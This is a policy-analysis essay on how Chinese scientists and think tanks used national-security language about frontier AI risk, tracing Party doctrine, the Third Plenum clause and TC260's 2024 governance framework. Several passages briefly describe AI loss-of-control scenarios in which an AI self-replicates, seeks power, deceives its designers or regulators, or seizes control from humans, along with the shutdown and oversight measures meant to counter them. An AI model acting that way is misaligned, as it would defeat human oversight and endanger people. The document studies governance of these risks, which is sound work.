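# How Chinese advocates of action on frontier AI risk have used national security language, and what came of it

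## Security doctrine, policy texts and actors

Frontier AI risk is the danger of very large harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. One possible cause is loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese), when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Another is catastrophic misuse, when people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for example with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or large cyberattacks. Some Chinese scientists, think tanks and safety organisations have warned of these dangers since about 2021. From late 2024, several of them used the terms of official Communist Party doctrine to present the dangers as national security matters.

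Over roughly the same period, frontier risk became more prominent in Chinese policy texts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding official catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, covered catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. One possible explanation is that advocates adopted the language of security in order to be heard and officials then listened, but both parts of this explanation are hypotheses. Testing them requires knowing what the Chinese word for security covers and how much weight different Chinese documents carry.

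### Anquan

The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Third Plenum decision, the reform programme that the Party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024, contains a short clause on AI: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Translating *anquan* as "security" here would be equally faithful.

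Describing the goal as AI "safety" or AI "security" leads to different policies. An AI safety regulator would test powerful models for dangerous behaviour and hold back those that fail. It would benefit from working with foreign testing bodies, because a method that prevents an accident in one country can prevent it in another. An AI security regulator would guard models, data and chips against theft and sabotage, cut reliance on foreign suppliers and keep politically hostile output away from Chinese users. It would see a foreign testing body's request for access to a Chinese model as a risk.

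Official English texts use both "safety" and "security". The Party's translation of the clause has "safety". The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its first principle. Outside translators differ too. In February 2024 TC260 issued a technical document for generative AI services, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English as "Basic Safety Requirements". Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call the draft "Basic Security Requirements". The contents support either title. According to CSET, the document covers more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, and also contains guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and a check on the hardware supply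 chain.

China's standard official formula for the AI it wants, "safe, reliable and controllable", is similarly ambiguous. "Controllable" can mean that people control the machine or that the Chinese state does. Sheehan judges that for years the context suggested the formula was about national security and sovereign control, and had little to do with the technical safety of the systems.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, thinks Western analysts have been too quick to read their own concerns into the word *anquan*. His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to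 recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised government policy, while the third named some, with official caveats. This is good evidence of what a company must do to launch a chatbot in China, but weaker evidence of what officials mean by *anquan* when discussing a model that could help someone build a weapon. The tools created for content regulation can also be used for other purposes. Ng notes in *AI Policy in China* that developers already file a safety self-assessment when they register a model, and that regulators could plausibly add biological weapons to it.

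### The holistic national security concept

Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of a new Commission for National Security under the Central Committee. The English version of his speech, *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), lists eleven kinds of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. The concept gives them unequal weight: the people's security is the "ultimate goal", but political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, is the "fundamental task". A section heading in the State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), puts political security first.

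The list has grown since. In February 2017 Xi gave a second speech on the concept and added cyberspace, big data, transport, fire prevention and hazardous chemicals. That October the Party's 19th Congress made the concept part of its basic strategy, according to Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security*. By 2022 official lists covered about twenty fields, including artificial intelligence. The official study materials for the Third Plenum decision group AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Ng. AI was therefore already part of the doctrine before anyone made the security case for frontier risk in late 2024, but advocates could still change which of AI's dangers counted as national security concerns.

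Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security* contrasts this breadth with the United States and other democracies, where he sees no concerted political discussion of how the concept of national security should evolve. Nyman's *Towards a global security studies* (2023) examines 140 Chinese texts from 1926 to 2022 and finds two lasting differences from the concept in Western scholarship. National security in China protects the party-state rather than simply the state, and the threats it guards against do not come mainly from abroad. Such a concept can cover an AI system that escapes its operators, since such an accident needs no foreign enemy, and it can equally cover a chatbot that criticises the Party.

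In his 2014 speech, Xi also told officials to attend to both development and security, because he saw development as the foundation of security and security as a precondition for development. Texts on AI repeat the pairing. TC260's first framework promises "equal emphasis on development and security", and its next principle is to put innovation first. Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation outruns governance, and that poor governance could stifle innovation.

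This pairing is a difficulty for advocates of regulation, because opponents can quote the same doctrine, including the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar of AI, used the phrase in the title of an analysis of China's generative AI rules, which regulators had softened in 2023 after scholars and companies objected to the draft. If falling behind the United States is a security threat, an argument from national security can lead to faster development as easily as to stricter testing.

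### What the label brings

Advocates still had practical reasons to want the national security label. The 2014 speech calls on the commission to centralise leadership and delegate responsibilities. The 2017 speech requires every region to set up a responsibility system for national security under its Party committee, and calls for more of the equipment, expertise and legal guarantees that security work needs. So once an issue counts as national security, some office is responsible for it and has grounds to ask for staff and funds. Nyman argues more generally that the label affects where resources go and which policies follow.

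Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese ministries measure their influence partly by the order in which they sign major regulations, and that these rankings affect budgets and careers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first managed internet content, and became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022 by taking on cybersecurity, data and algorithms. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, gained influence when the economy weakened. It signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

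The national security label also brings state control. After the AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, some of its staff reportedly had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan connect such measures with a government that increasingly views AI as a national security issue.

Political scientists call this move securitisation. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define it as a speech act in which a speaker presents an issue as an urgent matter of survival. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves normal politics and extraordinary measures become legitimate. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that the theory shifted attention from security issues themselves to how issues become security issues, and the advocates' writings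 can be studied this way. Nyman objects that the theory rests on a narrow Euro-American idea of security. The objection is a strong one here because China's security doctrine extends even to fire prevention and has made security part of routine administration, so an AI danger can become a security matter there without any emergency powers.

### How much a policy text binds

Ng describes Chinese AI policy as layers that run from hard to soft. The table gives six, in order of authority.

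| Kind of text | Who writes it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | The Party's Central Committee | Third Plenum decision (2024) |
| Law | The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | No comprehensive AI law as of mid-2025 |
| Binding regulation | Ministries and agencies, usually with the CAC in the lead | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023) |
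| Mandatory standard | The state standards authorities, with committees such as TC260 as drafters | Labelling method for AI-generated content (2025) |
| Voluntary standard | The same authorities and committees | Basic requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Non-binding framework or norm | TC260, or a ministry's expert committee | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) |

A policy text's practical effect can differ from its formal authority. A Party decision directs ministries, which may take years to act or do little, but it places no duty on companies. The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, then delayed it in favour of smaller changes to existing rules, although two groups of scholars had already written drafts with provisions relevant to frontier safety. By contrast, a voluntary standard can be binding in practice. A company must file its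 model with the CAC before a public launch, and Colville reports that the model has to meet the CAC's standards to get through the filing process.

A risk named in one document can also be left out of a later, more authoritative one. In a technical document of February 2024, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to long-term risks, namely deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse in cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but it set no concrete tests for them. The first draft of the corresponding national standard, which has more authority, appeared in May and, as Ng notes, did not specify the long-term risks. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft, describes it as aimed mainly at content that the Party finds objectionable. A mention of loss of control in a framework is therefore a modest achievement until it reappears in a text that companies must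 follow.

### The actors

Scientists raised the alarm first. The most prominent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, sits on several state advisory bodies and was, as of 2024, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Sheehan argues that such scientists have more say in policy than their American peers because academics fill the government's advisory bodies while company executives keep a lower profile. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects statements mostly from Chinese-language platforms, many of them from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. This is evidence against the suspicion, held by some foreigners, that the warnings are a show for outsiders.

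Another group is scholars with ties to the diplomatic and security establishment. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the best known. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and security service. The ministry's own priorities have been more traditional. Its head, Chen Yixin, reviewed ten years of the holistic concept in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* and singled out achievements including the 2020 Hong Kong security law, national security education and new security legislation. For the future, he wanted technological self-reliance and better tools against sanctions.

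The third group consists of organisations that work on AI safety. Concordia AI, with offices in Beijing and Singapore, does research and convenes experts. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions, started in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry, is closer to government. Their memberships overlap. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of CnAISDA names Fu, Yao and Xue Lan (an outside adviser to the State Council) as policy entrepreneurs whose standing the association has raised.

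Concordia AI, where Ng works, is both an actor in these events and a main English-language source on them. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Its reports of what a document contains are easy to check against the original. Its readings of official intent need more care, because Concordia wants officials to take frontier risk seriously and has an interest in finding that they do. For instance, *AI Safety in China #20* takes a new phrase in a Politburo readout, "unprecedented risks and challenges", as a sign of heightened concern about AI. That may well be right, but it is an inference from the wording.

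### Influence and its rivals

Four tests help to tell whether the security argument influenced a policy text.

TC260 listed self-replication and biological misuse in February 2024, months before the security case took shape. The security case therefore cannot explain their inclusion, and those risks reached Chinese standard-setters by some other route.

Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are rare. "Coordinate development and security" is stock language, so its appearance in both an advocate's essay and a state document doesn't show that one influenced the other. "Always under human control" is less common. An expert committee of the science ministry used the phrase in September 2021 to describe how AI should be kept, and Sheehan notes that nearly the same words appeared in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced.

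The overlap in people is a further clue. Xue Lan chaired the science ministry's committee and later joined Yao and foreign colleagues in warning of extreme AI risks. But taking part in policymaking does not mean that one's concerns prevail. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 also had input into the standard that Colville criticises, and core socialist values still came first in it.

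The hardest test of the security argument is to compare its results with those of advocates who used other language. The phrase about human control entered Xi's initiative from a document on ethics, without any appeal to the national security doctrine. If the security argument made a difference, advocates who used it should have achieved something that appeals to ethics, science and diplomacy had not, such as a place in a more binding text or the involvement of a new agency.

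Even a text that passes all four tests may have causes other than advocacy, such as the models becoming more capable. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence, so on this account some new attention to risk was likely whatever advocates wrote. But the weak economy discouraged tighter control, which makes the cycle a poor guide to how much regulation to expect.

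Incidents abroad may also have prompted new provisions. An attack or accident involving a foreign system gives regulators a reason to act and shows them what to look for. If so, the provisions should appear soon after the incident and address the same kind of failure.

Ideas also spread from foreign science. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) excerpts a Chinese think tank's paper on AI *anquan* that already cites Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 closely resembles the commitments international firms made in Seoul that May. If ideas spread this way, the content of a Chinese text would match foreign research, and the security vocabulary would serve to present it to a Chinese audience.

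Causation could run the other way, with agencies that seek wider powers producing the same texts. An office that wants authority over AI has reason to welcome, quote or even commission scholars who call AI a security threat. Sheehan reported in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing for leadership on AI governance. If the agency's ambition came first, one would expect new texts to expand its authority, whether or not they require anyone to test a model for loss of control.

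## 2021 to July 2024: scientists warn of loss of control

Chinese scientists were warning of loss of control at least three years before the national security case for acting on frontier AI risk took shape. If their warnings had already changed official texts by mid-2024, less of the official response can be attributed to the security case.

### Gao Wen's paper

In June 2021 the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published an article on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced the danger to three sources: algorithms and hardware are unreliable, people cannot interpret what happens inside the models, and a system with its own consciousness may be uncontrollable. Gao Wen, the laboratory director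 and state adviser, was one of the seven authors.

Sheehan summarises the mechanism they had in mind, which requires no malicious user. An AGI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next, in an "intelligence explosion" that takes it far beyond human cognitive abilities. They held that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared sufficient countermeasures.

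Nearly all of the work they proposed was for researchers and engineers. They wanted to assess an AGI by its abilities, motivation and behaviour, and they divided the countermeasures into two stages. During research, scientists should verify the underlying theory, make models interpretable, strictly constrain an AGI's basic values and standardise the technology. During application, developers should guard against dangers that people cause, select the system's motivations and give it human values. They also wanted international cooperation and more trained specialists.

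*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* drew much of its thinking from abroad. Its reference list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The term "motivation selection", for shaping a superintelligent system's goals, is Bostrom's. The list also includes contributions to a Chinese debate. In 2018 the computer scientists Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun published differing views on AGI in successive issues of a professional magazine. Huang, a co-author of the 2021 article, had asked in a newspaper in 2015 whether humans could build a "super brain".

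The journal ran the article in a themed series on AI *anquan* and *zizhu kekong*. The second phrase means "autonomous and controllable" and is a stock description of technology that does not depend on foreigners. An Academy consulting project of the same name funded the research. The preceding article, *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021), defines content security as protecting information and making sure that it meets political, legal and moral requirements. The project therefore covered self-reliance, content control and runaway AGI. In the series title, "controllable" means that China controls the technology, while "uncontrollability" in the AGI article's abstract refers to a machine with a will of its own. Frontier risk thus already had a place in a security programme in 2021, although the AGI article argued for it on technical grounds.

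Sheehan thinks the article mattered because of who Gao was, since its arguments were familiar abroad. Gao had led a Politburo study session, almost certainly the one Xi presided over in October 2018, more than two years before the article. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites that October 2018 session. The leadership evidently consulted Gao about AI, but it is unknown whether he ever spoke to them about catastrophe.

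Gao had access to the leadership, and he could use it to promote AI as well as to warn about it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. When the Politburo studied AI again in April 2025, the official headline stressed self-reliance and practical applications. The next month, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) issued staff and students a reading list that included an article by Gao on seizing AI's historic opportunity.

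### Two speeches at the United Nations

On the morning of 18 July 2023, a Chinese scientist and a Chinese diplomat both raised loss of control at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. The verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (2023), lets readers compare their wording.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, spoke as an invited expert and called his remarks a personal view. He said that existing systems, including generative AI, process information without understanding it, so people should not let them make life-and-death decisions or conduct diplomacy. He still saw a risk of human extinction from both near-term and long-term AI. In the near term, he said, people have found no way to protect themselves from a system that exploits human weaknesses, and such a system would not know what death means. In the long term, he said, humanity has given a superintelligence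 no practical reason to protect human beings, and finding one may take decades. Zeng suggested the answer might require people to change how they treat one another and other species.

Zeng's argument differs from the one in Gao's paper because the near-term danger he describes does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and part of his remedy is moral. His practical proposals were that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security, and that humans keep control of all AI-enabled weapons and make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

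Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, set out five principles. Under the first, "ethics first", he called for rules to prevent AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". SCMP headlined its report *China says AI should not become 'runaway horse'*, after this line. Under the second, safety and controllability, he said the world must prevent risks beyond human control and ensure that people can "press the pause button at critical moments". He also asked leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

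The rest of the speech was about the interests of states. Zhang wanted each country to be free to build a governance system that suited its national conditions. He accused certain developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to obstruct the technological progress of others. Loss of control was now a subject of official diplomacy, but Zhang's complaints about sovereignty and access to technology were much more specific.

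Zhang came closest to a security argument when he said that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would seriously threaten international peace and security. That phrase comes from the Security Council's mandate, so any speaker there would be likely to use it. The Brazilian ambassador asked members not to "overly securitize the topic" by concentrating discussion in the Council. He preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.

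There is no sign that Zeng shaped what Ambassador Zhang said. Zhang thanked both invited experts, but he could also draw on government texts, including a February 2023 concept paper for Xi's Global Security Initiative, in which the government offered to cooperate on AI security governance.

### From scientists to officials

Sheehan traces the concern from Chinese laboratories to the Party leadership, and cautions that some of the steps prove little. The science ministry's ethical norms of September 2021 mentioned human control, but they were non-binding and came from one ministry. The CAC's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, followed over the next year. They required safety or security evaluations, but their purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect users' economic and social rights, and extreme risks remained marginal.

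The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the discussion of AI risk. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists. That October Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing a paper. They warned of "large-scale loss of life" and possible human extinction, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, with its call for lasting human control, in the same month. The paper came out too close to the initiative to have influenced it much.

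A few weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks. Sheehan warns against reading too much into the signature. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared exclusion from international governance, so China would have signed even if it cared only about being included.

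In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing. The participants agreed on five red lines for AI development: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help in developing weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of a system's designers or regulators. The signatories included Yao and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI. In May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international safety commitments made in Seoul. Chinese and American officials also held talks on AI in Geneva that month.

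TC260 described very similar long-term risks in its technical document for generative AI, but it issued that document in February, before the Beijing meeting, so the meeting did not introduce these dangers into Chinese standards. Standard-setters and scientists were probably both following the same international research.

The table sorts the main texts by language. They describe a danger to people in general or to international peace, rather than to the Chinese state.

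| Text | Main language | Nearest approach to a security argument |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | Technical | Part of a project on AI security and self-reliance |
| Science ministry committee's norms, September 2021 | Ethical | None in the norm on human control |
| Zeng Yi at the UN Security Council, July 2023 | Humanitarian | Proposal for a Council working group on peace and security |
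| Zhang Jun at the same meeting | Ethical | Terrorist misuse as a threat to international peace |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Technical | Limits on help with weapons and on cyberattacks |

Concern was also uneven, with university groups producing most of China's technical safety research and the leading AI companies publishing relatively little. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, about two weeks before the Central Committee met, Shanghai AI Lab and a group of influential policy advisers asked governments to treat the results of safety research as public goods, fund them and share them through international networks.

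### The Third Plenum clause

The Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum decision on 18 July 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the decision is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029. Half a sentence of it is about AI safety.

The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), in the English text from China's State Council Information Office, states that the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A Party institute translated it, according to its first page. The Chinese original is vaguer about purpose because it has nothing corresponding to "ensure".

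The clause is in Chapter XIII, on modernising the national security system. The chapter has four items, on the national security system itself, public security, social governance and foreign-related security. AI comes under public security. The Chinese term, *gonggong anquan*, can equally mean "public safety", which suits the contents better. The item covers emergency command, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and biosecurity, and then cybersecurity, in the same sentence as AI. The drafters put law and order under social governance, and foreign sanctions and interference under foreign-related security. If they had thought of AI mainly as a danger to political order or as a foreign weapon, one of those items would have been the natural place for it.

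AI oversight is the only thing in the public security item that the drafters promise to institute. They promise to improve, refine or strengthen everything else. By July 2024 China already had binding AI rules, all largely about content. If the drafters regarded AI safety oversight as something still to be built, they probably meant more than those rules. This inference is only moderately strong, because they could also have meant to gather existing rules into one system.

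Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion from the text around the clause. He takes the clause to refer to large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. He is confident that it does not refer to worries about generated content, because the decision briefly covers generative AI in a separate section.

Alex Colville implicitly disagrees. In the China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), he quotes the separate clause, an instruction to the leadership to "improve the development and management mechanism of generative artificial intelligence", and presents the safety oversight system as a step towards that goal. This reading would bring the oversight clause much closer to content control. But the two clauses more likely describe separate tasks, because the Party put them in different places and used different verbs, "improve"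 for the management of generative AI and "institute" for safety oversight.

*100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* is an official study guide from Study Press, which is under the Party's Propaganda Department, and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which is under its Organisation Department. Question 97 asks why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. The guide calls AI *anquan* an important part of the holistic national security concept and gives three reasons for regulation: the technology is developing fast, high-quality growth depends on it, and China wants to take part in and lead global AI governance.

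The dangers the editors name are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, breaches of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. They do not mention loss of control, biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They come closest to frontier risk when they warn that a disruptive technology may carry security risks that are hard to foresee, and recall the harm done in the past by "development first, governance later". They do not mention censorship or ideology either, although "social stability", which they say AI will affect, could cover both. The English version uses "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in most of the answer for the same Chinese words.

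A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the scientists' concerns. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. The article is evidence that someone with access to the Party's main newspaper read the clause as covering frontier risk, though it does not establish that the drafters read it that way.

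On balance, the clause treats AI as a possible cause of large public emergencies. Frontier risk fits that category, but the clause does not mention it. The drafters were probably not thinking mainly of content control, but the wording does not exclude it, and much depended on which agency took up the task. The pairing with cybersecurity favoured the CAC, which has long experience in regulating content. The framework that TC260 published that September covered both frontier risks and content risks.

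### Whether the scientists moved the Party

The essays that made the security argument appeared after July 2024, so they cannot explain the clause. The scientists' warnings came before it and could help explain it, but so could ChatGPT and a wave of foreign regulation, which also came before it. The study guide directly supports the explanation based on foreign regulation, since it cites American standards, European rules and the British summit as reasons for China to regulate.

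The clause's wording is little evidence that the scientists influenced it, because it contains no distinctive phrase from Gao's paper, the Beijing statement or the ethical norms. Colville traces the idea of an AI safety oversight system to Xi's initiative of October 2023, which echoed the norms on human control. If he is right, the norms may have influenced the clause indirectly, but "supervision" and "*anquan*" are too common in Chinese official prose to prove it.

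The overlap in people is stronger evidence of influence, given the standing of Gao, Xue and Yao, but no public record shows that any of them helped draft the clause. Their access makes influence plausible, and the timing is compatible with it.

By the summer of 2024, advocates who appealed to science, ethics and the fate of humanity rather than national security had done fairly well. Xi had endorsed human control of AI, China had signed a declaration on frontier risk, and the Party had promised a new oversight system, perhaps partly because of these advocates. But none of these texts required companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, and there was still no such requirement when writers began making the national security case in late 2024.

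## September 2024: the first governance framework

Less than two months after the Central Committee promised an oversight system for AI, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a list of dangers such a system might cover. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has separate entries for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The framework is the baseline for judging the 2025 and 2026 editions.

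### Authorship and status

TC260 released the framework on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reported that Gao Lin, head of the CAC's Cyber Security Coordination Bureau, counted it among the government's "landmark achievements". Sheehan and Singer write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that the CAC guided the framework project and that a wide group of technical bodies, universities, laboratories and companies produced the second edition.

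The first edition does not list its drafters. The best evidence of who they were is the contributor list in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document issued that February. The long list includes the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), the national computer emergency response centre, Zhongguancun Laboratory, Zhejiang University, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute of the police ministry, and companies such as Baidu and Zhipu. TC260 probably drew on many of the same organisations for the framework.

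The framework is not binding. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies with functions similar to those of foreign AI safety institutes, compares it to the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency, NIST, and notes that it lacks specific guidance on carrying out its recommendations. Sheehan and Singer make the same comparison, but they expect China to turn this kind of framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

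### Twenty-six risks

TC260 divides 26 risks into two classes. Thirteen are inherent in the technology and come from models and algorithms (for example, nobody can explain an output), data (an attacker poisons the training set) or the surrounding systems (a software tool contains a backdoor). The other thirteen arise when people apply AI, and TC260 groups them as cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

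A table at the end pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, and each group of risks with broader governance measures. For hallucination, the technical countermeasures are making the system's reasoning easier to explain and following secure development standards. The governance measures are explainability research and a system for responsible research and development.

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. TC260 lists it among the ethical risks of applying AI, directly after an entry on how AI may change views of employment, fertility and education. TC260 gives loss of control one sentence, which describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans".

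This placement affects the remedies. Gao Wen and his co-authors had traced the danger to the technology itself. In the framework's table, explainability research applies only to risks from models and algorithms, and incident reporting and emergency response only to risks from AI systems. The one technical countermeasure for loss of control is that AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls might let a power company shut down a system it had bought, but they would not stop a model from copying itself out of a developer's laboratory, because the measure applies according to where people use a system, not what the system can do.

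One governance measure comes closer to addressing the problem. TC260 proposes to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", for which it gives no figure, and to require safety protection throughout their life cycle. Registration would cover application risks in general, including loss of control.

The framework also advises users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation and control, and to be able to switch quickly to human methods after an accident. It gives developers no matching instruction. It advises them to run regular safety tests, but names no dangerous capability to test for. It also advises them to find effective methods of alignment (making a model act on human values) so that ethical risks stay controllable. Since TC260 counts loss of control as an ethical risk, the alignment guideline arguably covers it.

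The phrase "loss of control" appears in the English text only in another entry, on economic and social risks, where it refers to a system such as a self-driving car malfunctioning after improper use or an attack. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two senses of the Chinese word *shikong*. In the first, a thing no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose command of it. The glossary also notes that Chinese writers had no established definition of *shikong* as applied to AI. A search for the term in Chinese policy texts will therefore find many passages about ordinary malfunctions.

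### Weapons and cyberattacks beside ideology

TC260 gives catastrophic misuse more space than loss of control and describes it in the language of security. Under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", it warns of serious risks to national, economic and public health security. It says AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. AI could also design cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across many targets. A separate entry covers more ordinary cyberattacks, including phishing and password cracking.

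The table below compares these passages with those on content, ideology and foreign supply. The word counts are for the official English text, excluding headings.

| Risk | Group | Words | Technical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Ethical | 32 | Emergency controls in key sectors |
| Misuse of dual-use items, including CBRN and cyber weapons | Real-world | 64 | Limits on services; tracing of end use |
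| Abuse for cyberattacks | Cyberspace | 47 | Protection of the model against tampering |
| Information and content safety | Cyberspace | 54 | Protection of the model against tampering |
| Cognitive warfare | Cognitive | 60 | Control of untruthful output; limits on profiling; better detection of AI-generated content |
| "Information cocoons" | Cognitive | 50 | Limits on profiling |
| Supply chain security | AI systems | 51 | Attention to suppliers; repair of flaws |

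The three entries on frontier risk and cyberattacks total 143 words, and the three on content and public opinion total 164. The framework gives more words to foreign export restrictions, the subject of the supply chain entry, than to loss of control. It mentions "ideological security" once, in a list of things that harmful content threatens, and does not mention core socialist values, which head the list of risks in the national standard for generative AI.

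The similar lengths are poor evidence of similar priority. China's binding AI rules already dealt mainly with content, so TC260 had less need to repeat their demands in a voluntary framework. TC260 may also have been writing for foreign readers, since it published an official English version and says the framework's purpose is to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But Sheehan and Singer, writing about the second edition, conclude that the main audience is domestic, partly because the framework has led to domestic standards and partly because TC260 released that edition at a Chinese cybersecurity event. The first edition came out at the same annual event.

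The countermeasures show how little TC260 had worked out. Protecting a model against tampering does not stop a criminal from using the intact model to write malicious code. The weapons measures are better. They call for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, and to trace how customers use their systems. But the table lists the training-data measure under harmful content and data leaks, not under weapons.

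### Four commentaries

After the release, the journal *China Information Security* published four commentaries on the framework. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state testing centre, oversees the journal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises all four.

A researcher at CNITSEC singled out the provisions on preventing loss of human control, along with those on value alignment and emergency response. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns". They quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that had produced the Beijing red lines. They also described AI as a dual-use technology that could amplify risks when combined with cyber and biological technology. The CESI paper focused on the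 standards needed to put the framework into effect, and professors at Zhejiang University discussed newer problems such as AI agents and robots.

Concordia concludes that frontier risks "featured prominently across expert commentaries". Its own summaries support this clearly for CNITSEC and Zhongguancun Laboratory and less clearly for the other two. Still, the CNITSEC researcher, writing in a journal for security professionals, singled out a risk that takes up one sentence near the end of TC260's list.

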